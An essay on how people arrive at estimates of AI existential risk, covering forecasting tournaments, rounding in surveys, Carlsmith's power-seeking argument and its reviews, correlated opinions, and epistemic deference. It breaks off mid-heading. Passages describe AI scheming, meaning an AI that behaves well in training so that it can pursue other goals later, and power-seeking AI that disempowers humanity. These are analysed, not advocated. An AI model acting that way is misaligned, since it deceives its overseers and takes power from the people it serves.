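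The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, tracked participants' forecasts as they argued, whereas surveys record opinions at one moment. Its 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events over months or a few years. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

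Participants saw one another's estimates for months, but the organisers found very little convergence within teams, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active. This suggests that seeing other people's estimates does not reliably draw people together. At the end, the AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For 2050, the experts' median was 1.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.03%. One expert who took part remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but agreed that the overall change was small.

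The tournament is good evidence that people don't simply drift toward whatever numbers they see. It is weaker evidence about the safety community, where people want jobs and grants from each other and may work together for years. Participants also received background material that included earlier expert estimates, so even their first forecasts weren't fully independent of the published figures. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when there were fewer figures to copy.

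A forum writer who is sceptical of extinction risk later extracted the raw answers and measured their spread. The superforecasters' estimates look tightly clustered on an ordinary percentage scale, since half of them put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less. But they are extremely spread out on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten. The highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.0001% differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the first is a thousand times the second.

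Whether estimates cluster depends partly on the scale. The participants who agreed most closely on the 2100 question were 15 general experts on existential risk, the tournament's nearest equivalent to the safety community. Their estimates still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, but none was an extreme outlier. They were as divided as the other participants on the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2030.

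Copying would explain why the estimates agree more closely for 2100 than for 2030, because people in the field often quote a figure for the century and hardly ever one for 2030, so anyone asked about 2030 has to work it out themselves. But the 2030 risk is also much smaller, and people are bad at distinguishing one very small probability from another. The AI experts also agreed less about 2030 than about 2100. With 15 people and no record of what they had read, the data fit either explanation.

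In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants said their changes didn't come from arguments they heard during the project. The institute had chosen people for their disagreement, so a large shift was unlikely, but they barely moved even though they knew each other's figures well. Reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI also gave very different estimates, although they had all read the same argument.

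Field's survey included a small experiment that tested arguments presented without a group's estimates. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried about AI, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions that followed, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

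People's estimates do converge when they see other people's numbers on less familiar questions. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who worked in groups of 12. Each student answered factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in a year, five times over, and was paid for accurate answers. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw their group's average and some saw everyone's answers. Students who saw others' estimates gave answers that were closer together and grew more confident, but their group's average became no more accurate.

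Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 120 and 150, for an average of 110. After seeing the average, they all move nine tenths of the way toward it, to 105, 111 and 114. Each guess is now closer to the truth, so a person who only wants the best answer for herself is right to move. But the average is still 110, so the group's estimate has not improved.

But an outsider who hears the new guesses would wrongly conclude that the answer lies between 105 and 114. The original guesses ran from 60 to 150, a vague range that included the right answer. Lorenz and his colleagues found this too, and noted that as the range shrinks, the truth can end up near its edge or outside it. If the same happens with p(doom), a policymaker who takes a community's lowest and highest estimates as the limits of reasonable opinion would be too sure of both.

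Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that the outcome depends on who sees whose answers. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and had them estimate quantities such as the calories in a dish. Everyone answered once, then revised twice. In some groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In other groups, one person's answer reached everybody. People in a third set of groups saw no one else's answers.

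In the evenly connected groups, people's answers moved closer together and the average became more accurate, an improvement Lorenz hadn't found. People with better first answers tended to revise them less, so the group moved toward their answers. Where one person was at the centre, the group moved toward that person's answer, and the average became more accurate only if that answer was on the same side of it as the truth.

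Cotra's prominence in Clarke's deference survey suggests that, on timelines, the community in 2022 looked more like the groups with one central figure. Nobody has mapped who influences p(doom) estimates, but the differences between MIRI and other employers suggest that there may be several centres of influence.

Even an evenly connected community might not benefit as Becker's groups did. In those groups, stubbornness was a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who knows a lot about food has good reason to ignore a stranger's guess about calories. It's much less clear what makes people stubborn about p(doom). Yudkowsky and LeCun hold firmly to opinions at opposite ends of the range, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

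## Round numbers

In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the respondents from the Future of Humanity Institute may have clustered at 10% without copying each other, because many people say 10% for anything they think is unlikely but not very unlikely. Two colleagues who privately believe 8% and 13% will both say 10% if they round to the nearest ten. They will seem to agree, although the second person's estimated odds of catastrophe are about 1.7 times the first's.

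"Heaping" is survey researchers' term for an excess of answers at round values such as 5%, 10% and 50%. Rounding can exaggerate disagreement. If two people at 14% and 16% rounded to the nearest 10%, they would say 10% and 20%, and one would seem twice as worried as the other.

### How people round

Economists have studied rounding mostly through questions about people's own lives. In 1997 Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reported that most of their respondents rounded percentages to the nearest five. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined older Americans' answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey, between 2002 and 2014. Of the answers about the chance of living to 75, about 22% were exactly 50%, another 20% were 0 or 100%, and only 1.4% were not multiples of five. About half of the respondents rounded less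 near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so someone might distinguish 2% from 5% but call anything between 35% and 45% "40%". People with more education tended to round less.

Manski and Molinari had earlier suggested, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), that people round either to keep things simple or because they only roughly know the answer. They proposed using a person's other answers to infer the range of values a rounded answer could represent. Suppose a woman answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 percent to four questions about money. Giustinelli and colleagues, using a method they developed from this idea, would infer that she rounds to the nearest five near the ends of the scale and to the nearest ten in the middle. Her 5% would then represent a value between 2.5% and 7.5%, and her 30% a value between 25% and 35%.

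Someone who answered 10% to both of Bensinger's questions would count as rounding to the nearest ten, so each 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%. The odds at 15% are more than three times the odds at 5%. But the method works best with many answers from each person, and Bensinger asked only two questions, whereas the older Americans gave about 107 answers each on average.

An answer of 50% is harder to interpret because it may not be a probability. Several surveys had found suspiciously many 50s for unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that the excess vanished when people chose from a list of options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attributed the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they don't know. Someone whose p(doom) is 50% may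 have thought hard and found the arguments evenly balanced, or may have no idea. Some of the Harvard audience members who chose the 40–60% band before hearing the speakers may have meant that they didn't know.

One remedy is for p(doom) surveys to ask respondents whether each number is a good estimate or they don't know the chances. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did this in *Measuring risk perceptions*, where 1,020 people judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Many of Bensinger's respondents volunteered that their numbers were uncertain or unstable, and one gave ranges instead, 10–50% and 10–90%, which Bensinger had to leave off his chart.

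### What rounding costs

Rounding would matter little if the dropped digits were only noise. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics that the Good Judgment Project collected between 2011 and 2015. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they divided the probability scale into equal ranges, moved every forecast to the middle of its range and scored it again.

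| Number of ranges | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions account for much of the superforecasters' loss, since their median rises in error were only about 10%, 55% and 142%. The percentages also look large because superforecasters' errors were tiny to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven ranges, about 7%, makes the error 13 times as large. Still, the best forecasters' fine distinctions clearly contained information, whereas untrained people working alone lost only 0.5% when their forecasts were rounded to seven ranges.

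Those forecasters predicted events an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and they found out whether they were right. With p(doom), nobody can tell whether someone who says 12% has noticed something that someone who says 10% has missed.

### Counting the tens

Nobody seems to have published a count of the round answers in any survey of p(doom), but Bensinger released his raw data. His write-up also gives the exact answers of 27 of his 44 respondents, those who left comments or gave the same pair of answers as someone else.

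| Answer | Catastrophe from too little safety research | Catastrophe from misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Other multiples of five | 6 | 12 |
| Anything else | 6 | 6 |

These 27 people don't represent the whole survey. Two people are more likely to match if they both use round numbers, and Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left more comments. The counts are therefore minimums, but at least 8 of 44 people (18%) answered exactly 10% on the research question. Although those eight people agreed on that question, their answers on misalignment were 5%, 10% (three people), 12%, 15% (two people) and 50%.

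Respondents who left comments rounded much less than the older Americans did. Twelve of their 38 answers, including 1.9%, 68% and 73%, weren't multiples of five.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers also shows a hint of heaping. On one of its extinction questions, the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%, so at least about one respondent in twenty must have answered exactly 5%.

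A few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at exactly 0%. They probably meant "very small", but no evidence could raise an estimate of literally 0%, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

### Answers that depend on the form

Clarke's 2020 survey gave respondents a fixed list of 33 answers, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. They could answer 8% but not 13%, for which the nearest options were 10% and 15%. One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 98% and 96%, would have had to choose between 95% and certainty on Clarke's list.

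Bensinger objected that offering so many low options makes low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much. Close options at the bottom make sense because moving from 1% to 2% doubles the odds, but moving from 98% to 99% does too, and Clarke's list had no options there. Bensinger's own survey asked for a number without giving a list of options, and questions of that kind produced too many 50s in the health surveys.

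The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect among the general public, whose median estimate changed by orders of magnitude with the response format. This may be partly because some formats make small probabilities awkward to express. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001% on a percentage scale, but just a million on a "1 in ___" scale. People who aren't used to decimals may settle for 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than what they believe.

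### Two decimal places

At the other extreme, some people give figures that look too exact to have been copied. In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 2.76% by 2040. The writer listed 11 reasons why doom might not happen, gave each a probability, and combined them into a baseline of 30.63%. The writer then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed.

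The writer had expected a figure between 1% and 5% before starting, and admitted to relying on "vibes and guesswork" at many points. The calculation multiplied the probability by all three factors, but factors like these should multiply the odds, which would have given 3.8%. A commenter pointed out that multiplying the probability can't produce an answer above 9%, even if the baseline is 100%.

In 2026 the writer called the adjustments a mistake and published a new p(doom) of 17.42%. The baseline had risen only to 42.22%. Most of the change came from dropping two of the three adjustments and replacing the third with a weighted average, which gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% by 2050. Here is what the same two numbers give under other choices:

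| How the writer could have combined 42.22% and 0.88% | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% weight on the superforecasters | 21.55% |
| 60% weight (the writer's choice) | 17.42% |
| 70% weight | 13.28% |
| 60% weight, averaging the logarithms of the odds | 4.9% |

The writer called the 60% largely arbitrary and said a logarithmic adjustment was also possible. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, about AI killing at least 10% of humanity. With a method this imprecise, even the first digit of 17.42% is uncertain.

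Neither estimate is independent. The list of reasons came from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom and puts the risk at roughly 50%, and in both years deference to superforecasters cut the result by more than half. But the writer published the baseline separately, so a reader can remove the deference and recover something close to an independent impression of 42%. A bare "10%" may be just as much of a mixture, but readers can't separate its parts.

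### What a cluster at 10% shows

A cluster of people at 10% gives some information about their beliefs. If they round to the nearest ten, few of them think the risk is below 5% or above 15%. The cluster gives much less information about how they reached those beliefs. Suppose 100 people have never discussed AI, and their beliefs are spread evenly between 2% and 30%. If they can answer only 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and each picks the nearest, 27 of them will say 10% and 54 will say 20%. About four fifths of them would give one of the same two answers, even though nobody copied anyone else.

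Two people giving the same unusual number is much stronger evidence of copying than two people giving the same round number. Suppose one person in five would say 10% without having heard anyone else's figure, which is roughly the rate in Bensinger's survey (although some of his respondents may have been copying). If Ann says 10% and then Bob does, the match has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of copying, because Bob was certain to say 10% if he copied Ann and had a one in five chance of saying it if he didn't. If they had both said 17%, which perhaps one person in a hundred would say unprompted, the ratio would be 100. Recurring unusual figures are therefore useful for tracing who influenced whom, though this method misses people who borrow a 17% and pass it on as "about 20%".

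Researchers could also ask the same people about unrelated events that they consider about as likely as an AI catastrophe. If people answered 10% equally often for those events, rounding would be enough to explain the cluster. If they answered 10% much more often for AI, something about the subject would be drawing them to that number, perhaps a colleague's estimate or a headline.

Bensinger's two questions allow a crude version of this comparison. Among the 27 people whose answers he printed, the most common answer was 10% to the question about safety research and 50% to the one about misalignment. Only three of the eight who answered 10% to one question gave the same answer to the other. If they had all been reciting a standard figure for AI risk, more of them would probably have given it both times.

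## Shared arguments and the number of independent opinions

Two people who put p(doom) at 5% and 40% have not copied each other's number, but they may have taken their reasons from the same text. A mistake in that text would then affect both estimates. Readers should know how much reasoning the two people share before treating their estimates as separate opinions.

### Where the reasons come from

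The best-known argument for AI catastrophe is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, that these systems will have goals that conflict with human welfare, and that they will use their abilities to pursue those goals at our expense. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people who have discussed a version of it favourably. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were also among the five people whom respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey most often deferred to on AI timelines.

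Many newcomers meet the argument in the form Carlsmith gave it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He called it the "core argument" behind much of the existing concern, and cited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had made versions of it since 2008. Other people then reused his version. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as a project for a course on machine-learning safety. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises. All three texts present the same argument.

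### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion | 65% |
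| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek unintended power than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

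Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he asked readers to hold the figures very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% but left the original premise figures in place, so readers can't tell which premise estimates had changed.

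Other people's views also went into the 5%. Carlsmith based the 65% on timelines on recent investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert and personal opinion, and didn't argue for it in the report. He thanked Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky for input on earlier stages of the project, and Kokotajlo later reviewed the report. These five are the people Clarke's respondents named most. Carlsmith also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and said he had tried to allow for this, though only hazily.

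In a forum discussion of the draft, he listed the public estimates that came most readily to mind, which were 10% by 2100, from the philosopher Toby Ord, and two survey medians of 5%. He may well have reached his own 5% from the premises alone. But he would have had more reason to recheck the premises if they had multiplied to 0.1% or 60%, so familiar estimates can influence a calculation even when they aren't inputs.

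### Twelve reviews of one argument

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) contains the instructions to read the report, answer a set of questions and email back the answers. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects 12 reviews from 2021 to 2023, each with a probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers therefore all used the same definition and time limit, which is rare for p(doom) estimates.

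| Reviewer | Probability | A main reason for the difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | over 77% | Expects a poor response even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 65% | Expects the relevant AI systems around 2030 |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 30% | Thinks alignment is harder |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 12% | Thinks damaging failures are likelier |
| Neel Nanda, AI researcher | 9% | Thinks alignment is harder |
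| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | More hopeful about avoiding damaging failures |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | Much longer timelines |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects people to respond well to early failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, later at OpenAI | 0.5% | Longer timelines, and thinks people could correct failures |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Thinks it may be easy to train AIs not to seek power |
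| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | May have misread some premises |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | Doubts that humanity would lose power permanently |

The highest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers is nearly four million times the lowest, even though they had all read the same argument and his own probabilities. Reading the same argument clearly doesn't force people to reach the same conclusion. So if the members of a group agree closely on p(doom), having all learned the argument from Carlsmith isn't enough to explain why.

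Carlsmith's figures may have influenced the reviewers' answers. Of the 11 reviewers who gave a separate probability for the second premise, four answered 80%, the same as Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner gave Carlsmith's figure for three premises in a row, and his result was ten times lower only because he disagreed about the other three. These matches could reflect anchoring, sincere agreement or a shared liking for round numbers.

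The two reviewers at 2% reached that total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build the relevant systems by 2070, but a 95% chance that misaligned ones would cause a trillion dollars of damage if people did build and deploy them. The anonymous engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. In a list of p(doom) figures, their matching totals would seem to confirm each other.

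Carlsmith's method may also have pushed everyone's estimates in the same direction. Garfinkel's premise probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to about 44%, but he put his real estimate at 65%. Both suspected what the community calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and so end up with a product that is too low. Someone who believes each of six premises at 95% should end up at 74%, but if she writes 90% for each, she gets 53%.

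Carlsmith had anticipated this and rebuilt the argument with three premises, which again gave about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. A forecaster in the forum discussion said that good forecasters commonly break questions into steps, and that this usually corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

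A second shared error would come from catastrophes that the six premises leave out, such as one that could happen if someone built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases, and in the forum discussion he thought they made up no more than about half of the risk. If they did make up half, every estimate based only on multiplying the premises would be too low by a factor of two. Comparing the reviewers' answers would not reveal this, because halving all of them leaves their ratios the same.

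### How closely people checked the arguments

Some critics think the community accepted its standard arguments too easily. The forecaster Nuño Sempere explained in a January 2023 essay why he distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He objected that the arguments are long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts, so errors can enter at each step. He also argued that a community worried about AI puts more effort into finding and spreading reasons to worry than reasons not to, so a newcomer will have heard the best arguments on one side and weaker ones on the other. He still thought the risk was important.

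Soares's review contains a reply to the first objection, though he wrote it before Sempere's essay. He thinks survival requires a chain of things to go right, and that there are many ways to fail. If so, doubts about each link should make people more worried. People disagree about which outcome needs the longer chain. In any case, Sempere's objection applies much less to Carlsmith's 5%, which already combines doubts about several steps.

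His point about the social setting is harder to answer by argument, and the history of the arguments offers some evidence for it. A few writers, including Garfinkel, have said that the case for AI risk shifted over the years. If a community replaces its reasons but keeps its conclusion, the reasons may not have been what convinced it. Carlsmith did not think much had changed. In his view, the basic idea was still that powerful agents with bad goals would have reason to disempower people.

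Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more technical criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), originally a memo for a retreat. He thinks the field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas", and he worried that activists were already using them to call for laws. His main target was the "counting argument" for scheming, which means an AI behaving well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because many different goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and only a few of them are the ones its developers wanted.

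An essay whose draft inspired Turner parodies this argument. Of the neural networks that fit their training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so by the same reasoning nearly every trained network should fail on new data. But trained networks usually do well on new data, because training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit.

Turner had made a related complaint in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), about words being used in place of evidence. He quoted an old memo that mocked AI researchers for labelling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believing the labels. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a good example of how this could make an argument go wrong. Companies may well want AI that is "goal-directed" in the sense that it gets tasks done, but the argument for catastrophe needs AI that is "goal-directed" in the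 sense that it tries to control everything. Someone who accepts both claims may not notice that the word has changed meaning.

The replies to Turner mostly accept part of what he wrote. One commenter under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* said that the people best known for counting arguments, such as Hubinger, don't endorse the version he attacked. Another, under *Dreams of AI alignment*, said that the relevant people already agree that the terms are suggestive, and that the terms do little harm once someone has worked with them technically. Carlsmith, who had written a long report on scheming, welcomed the essay with the parody. He thought arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention, given how central they are.

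Turner's critics may therefore be right about the experts, while he is right about everyone else. If Hubinger holds a careful version of the argument and most readers repeat a cruder one that he would reject, then those readers have adopted his conclusion but not his reasons, though they think they have both. A survey that asked people to state the argument that convinced them would show how common this is, but I know of none.

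### Whether a follower's agreement is evidence

Philosophers have argued about how much the agreement of followers should count. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the guru gives a listener some evidence, but hearing a thousand followers agree adds none, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong.

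Goldman argues that a second opinion is evidence only to the extent that agreement is more likely when the first opinion is right than when it is wrong. Suppose Ann says that the risk of catastrophe is high, and Bob agrees. If he was certain to agree whether she was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. If he would have agreed 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is about 1.2, so his agreement adds a little evidence.

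David Coady, in "When Experts Disagree" (2006), thinks that even people who defer completely can add evidence, because they chose whom to follow. If Bob is good at recognising who understands AI, his choice of Ann is evidence that she does. Jennifer Lackey, in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), stresses that someone who relies on Ann can still watch for signs that she is wrong, and would stop relying on her if they found any. Lackey thinks that most real dependence between informed people is of this kind, so the number of people who hold a view is usually some evidence for it.

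Goldman can accept most of this, since a follower who would notice Ann's mistakes is less likely to agree with her when she is wrong. The remaining question is how often followers would notice. In the safety community, that probably depends on the step of the argument. Many readers could tell if Carlsmith had overrated the commercial incentives to build AI, but far fewer could tell if he had misjudged how training shapes an AI's goals. Agreement from readers who could catch only the first mistake would add something to the case for his second premise but almost nothing to the case for his third.

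Disagreeing with Ann doesn't make someone's opinion informative either. A person who would say 0.4% or 77% regardless of the evidence also fails Goldman's test. The reviewers' estimates vary widely, which shows that they didn't simply adopt Carlsmith's figure, but some of the variation may come from temperament.

Small contributions from followers could add up. If ten people each add a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they multiply the odds by about 6. But that assumes they would catch different mistakes, and people who have read the same texts will tend to miss the same ones.

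### Counting the opinions

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap costs. Suppose *n* people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same error. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

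To see why, suppose each person's error has variance *s*². The average of the *n* estimates has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, because each person's error has correlation *r* with each of the *n* − 1 others. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *s*² / *m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
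|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation *r* between people's errors is 0.3, 100 people count as about three independent ones. If a typical individual error is 20 percentage points, averaging 100 independent people would cut it to 2 points, but averaging these 100 cuts it only to 11. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r* however many people someone consults, so after the first few, further opinions add very little. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined this limit in "Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources" (1985).

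People from outside the group can add much more. At *r* = 0.3, going from 100 group members to 1,000 raises the effective number of opinions by less than 0.1. Adding one equally reliable person whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise it by 1, provided the listener gave her opinion the proper weight, nearly a quarter of the total. A plain average of 101 people would give her less than 1%.

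Nobody knows what *r* is for p(doom), because measuring people's errors requires knowing the right answer. If three people say 5%, 10% and 15%, and the right figure is 10%, one is too low, one is right and one is too high. If the right figure is 40%, all three are far too low. The wide range among Carlsmith's reviewers rules out an *r* close to 1, but they could still share a large error, for example because the six premises leave out some scenarios.

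There is also no reason to expect *r* to be the same for every pair of people. Two colleagues at MIRI probably share more errors than a MIRI researcher and an academic philosopher do. Even if 100 people form two camps of 50, with *r* at 0.6 inside each camp and 0 between them, they count as only about three independent opinions.

Researchers could measure *r* using many questions that resolve within a year or two, such as when an AI system will reach a given score on a test. They would check how often people who read the same forums were wrong in the same direction. The result would apply to short-term forecasts about AI and be a rough guide to *r* for timelines. It would be a poor guide to *r* for p(doom), because shared errors about test scores may be unrelated to shared errors about whether anyone can control a system more capable than themselves.

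## Whether one should defer at all

Even if a newcomer works out that a hundred colleagues amount to about three independent opinions, she still has to decide how far those three should move her. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives a very demanding answer. Epistemic modesty is the view that a person's credence should follow the balance of informed opinion, with no extra weight for her own view. In Lewis's version, her conviction counts for as much as that of one other equally good judge, and for almost nothing if many people know more than she does.

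Lewis was writing about beliefs in general, not p(doom) or timelines, and his examples include the minimum wage and which day to put the bins out. But if he is right, most people in the safety community should hold a p(doom) close to the best judges' collective estimate, however convincing they find their own reasons.

### Lewis's argument

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure that it's an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so he says 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam's only extra reason to trust the 80% is that it's his own estimate, and that isn't evidence about the tree.

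Adam has no better way of choosing between his answer and Beatrice's than a coin toss, and Oliver's answer has a smaller squared error than a coin toss would give on average. If the tree is an oak, Adam's squared error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, which averages 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't an oak, Adam's and Beatrice's average 0.40 and Oliver's is 0.36.

Adam might object that averaging ignores his good reasons for 80%. Lewis replies that the 80% already reflects those reasons. If Adam averages and then moves back toward 80% because the leaf shape still looks convincing, he counts that evidence twice.

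The gain grows with the number of judges, though much more slowly if they share errors. When other people know much more than Adam, Lewis thinks he should give his own view almost no weight, just as someone who can read an atomic clock should give almost no weight to her sundial.

Experts are sometimes wrong, but Lewis thinks people are bad at spotting when to ignore them, and suggests they ask themselves "How are you better?" A critic who shows that economists predict badly hasn't shown that she predicts any better, and if ideology biases economists, it may bias her too. Even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus seemed to him to be wrong more often than not, though he gives no count. He recommends that people investigate their hunches but bet on the consensus.

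Lewis treats private evidence similarly. Suppose a researcher has an unpublished experiment in which a model hid its goals, and it has moved her p(doom) from 10% to 40%. Lewis would have her adopt the figure she expects other well-informed people would give after seeing the experiment. She can then publish it and see how they respond. If they only move from 10% to 12%, she probably overrated her result.

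### Equals who disagree

Philosophers had been arguing about Adam and Beatrice's situation for about a decade before Lewis wrote. They call such people epistemic peers. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equals in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness, and have seen the same evidence and arguments.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less sure of her own answer and about equally confident in her friend's. This is conciliationism, the view that disagreement with a peer is a reason to move toward the peer's view. Adam Elga defended a version that gives the peer's view the same weight as one's own.

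Thomas Kelly's early work defends the opposite, steadfast view. If the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly, the numbers on the bill still support $43, even though the other friend got $45. If the two friends' opinions deserve equal weight, they cancel out, and only the bill is left to decide between the two answers. Kelly later moved to a middle position in which both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count.

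Each view has a drawback. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's defence of equal weight, grants that steadfastness lets people trust themselves and stops others from overruling how things seem to them. But people who stand firm often claim some special insight, and if they have it, the other person was never really their peer. Kelly's advice is also hard to follow, because the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure that she did the sum correctly.

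Conciliationists do allow exceptions. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would let the first friend conclude that the second had miscalculated. Yudkowsky and LeCun could each regard the other's view of AI catastrophe as just as clearly wrong, but neither can prove it with anything as simple as the total on a bill.

Elga's own theory is more permissive toward people with strong opinions than Lewis's. He discusses two friends on opposite sides of the abortion debate who also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions. Each thinks the other has been wrong repeatedly, so neither has to regard the other as a peer on abortion. Disagreements about p(doom) often look like this. Someone at 60% and someone at 1% will probably also disagree about how training shapes an AI's goals, how governments would react to early accidents, and whether long chains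 of argument can be trusted. Elga would let both of them stay roughly where they are. Lewis would ask what Oliver should think, and Oliver still has no reason to prefer either one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

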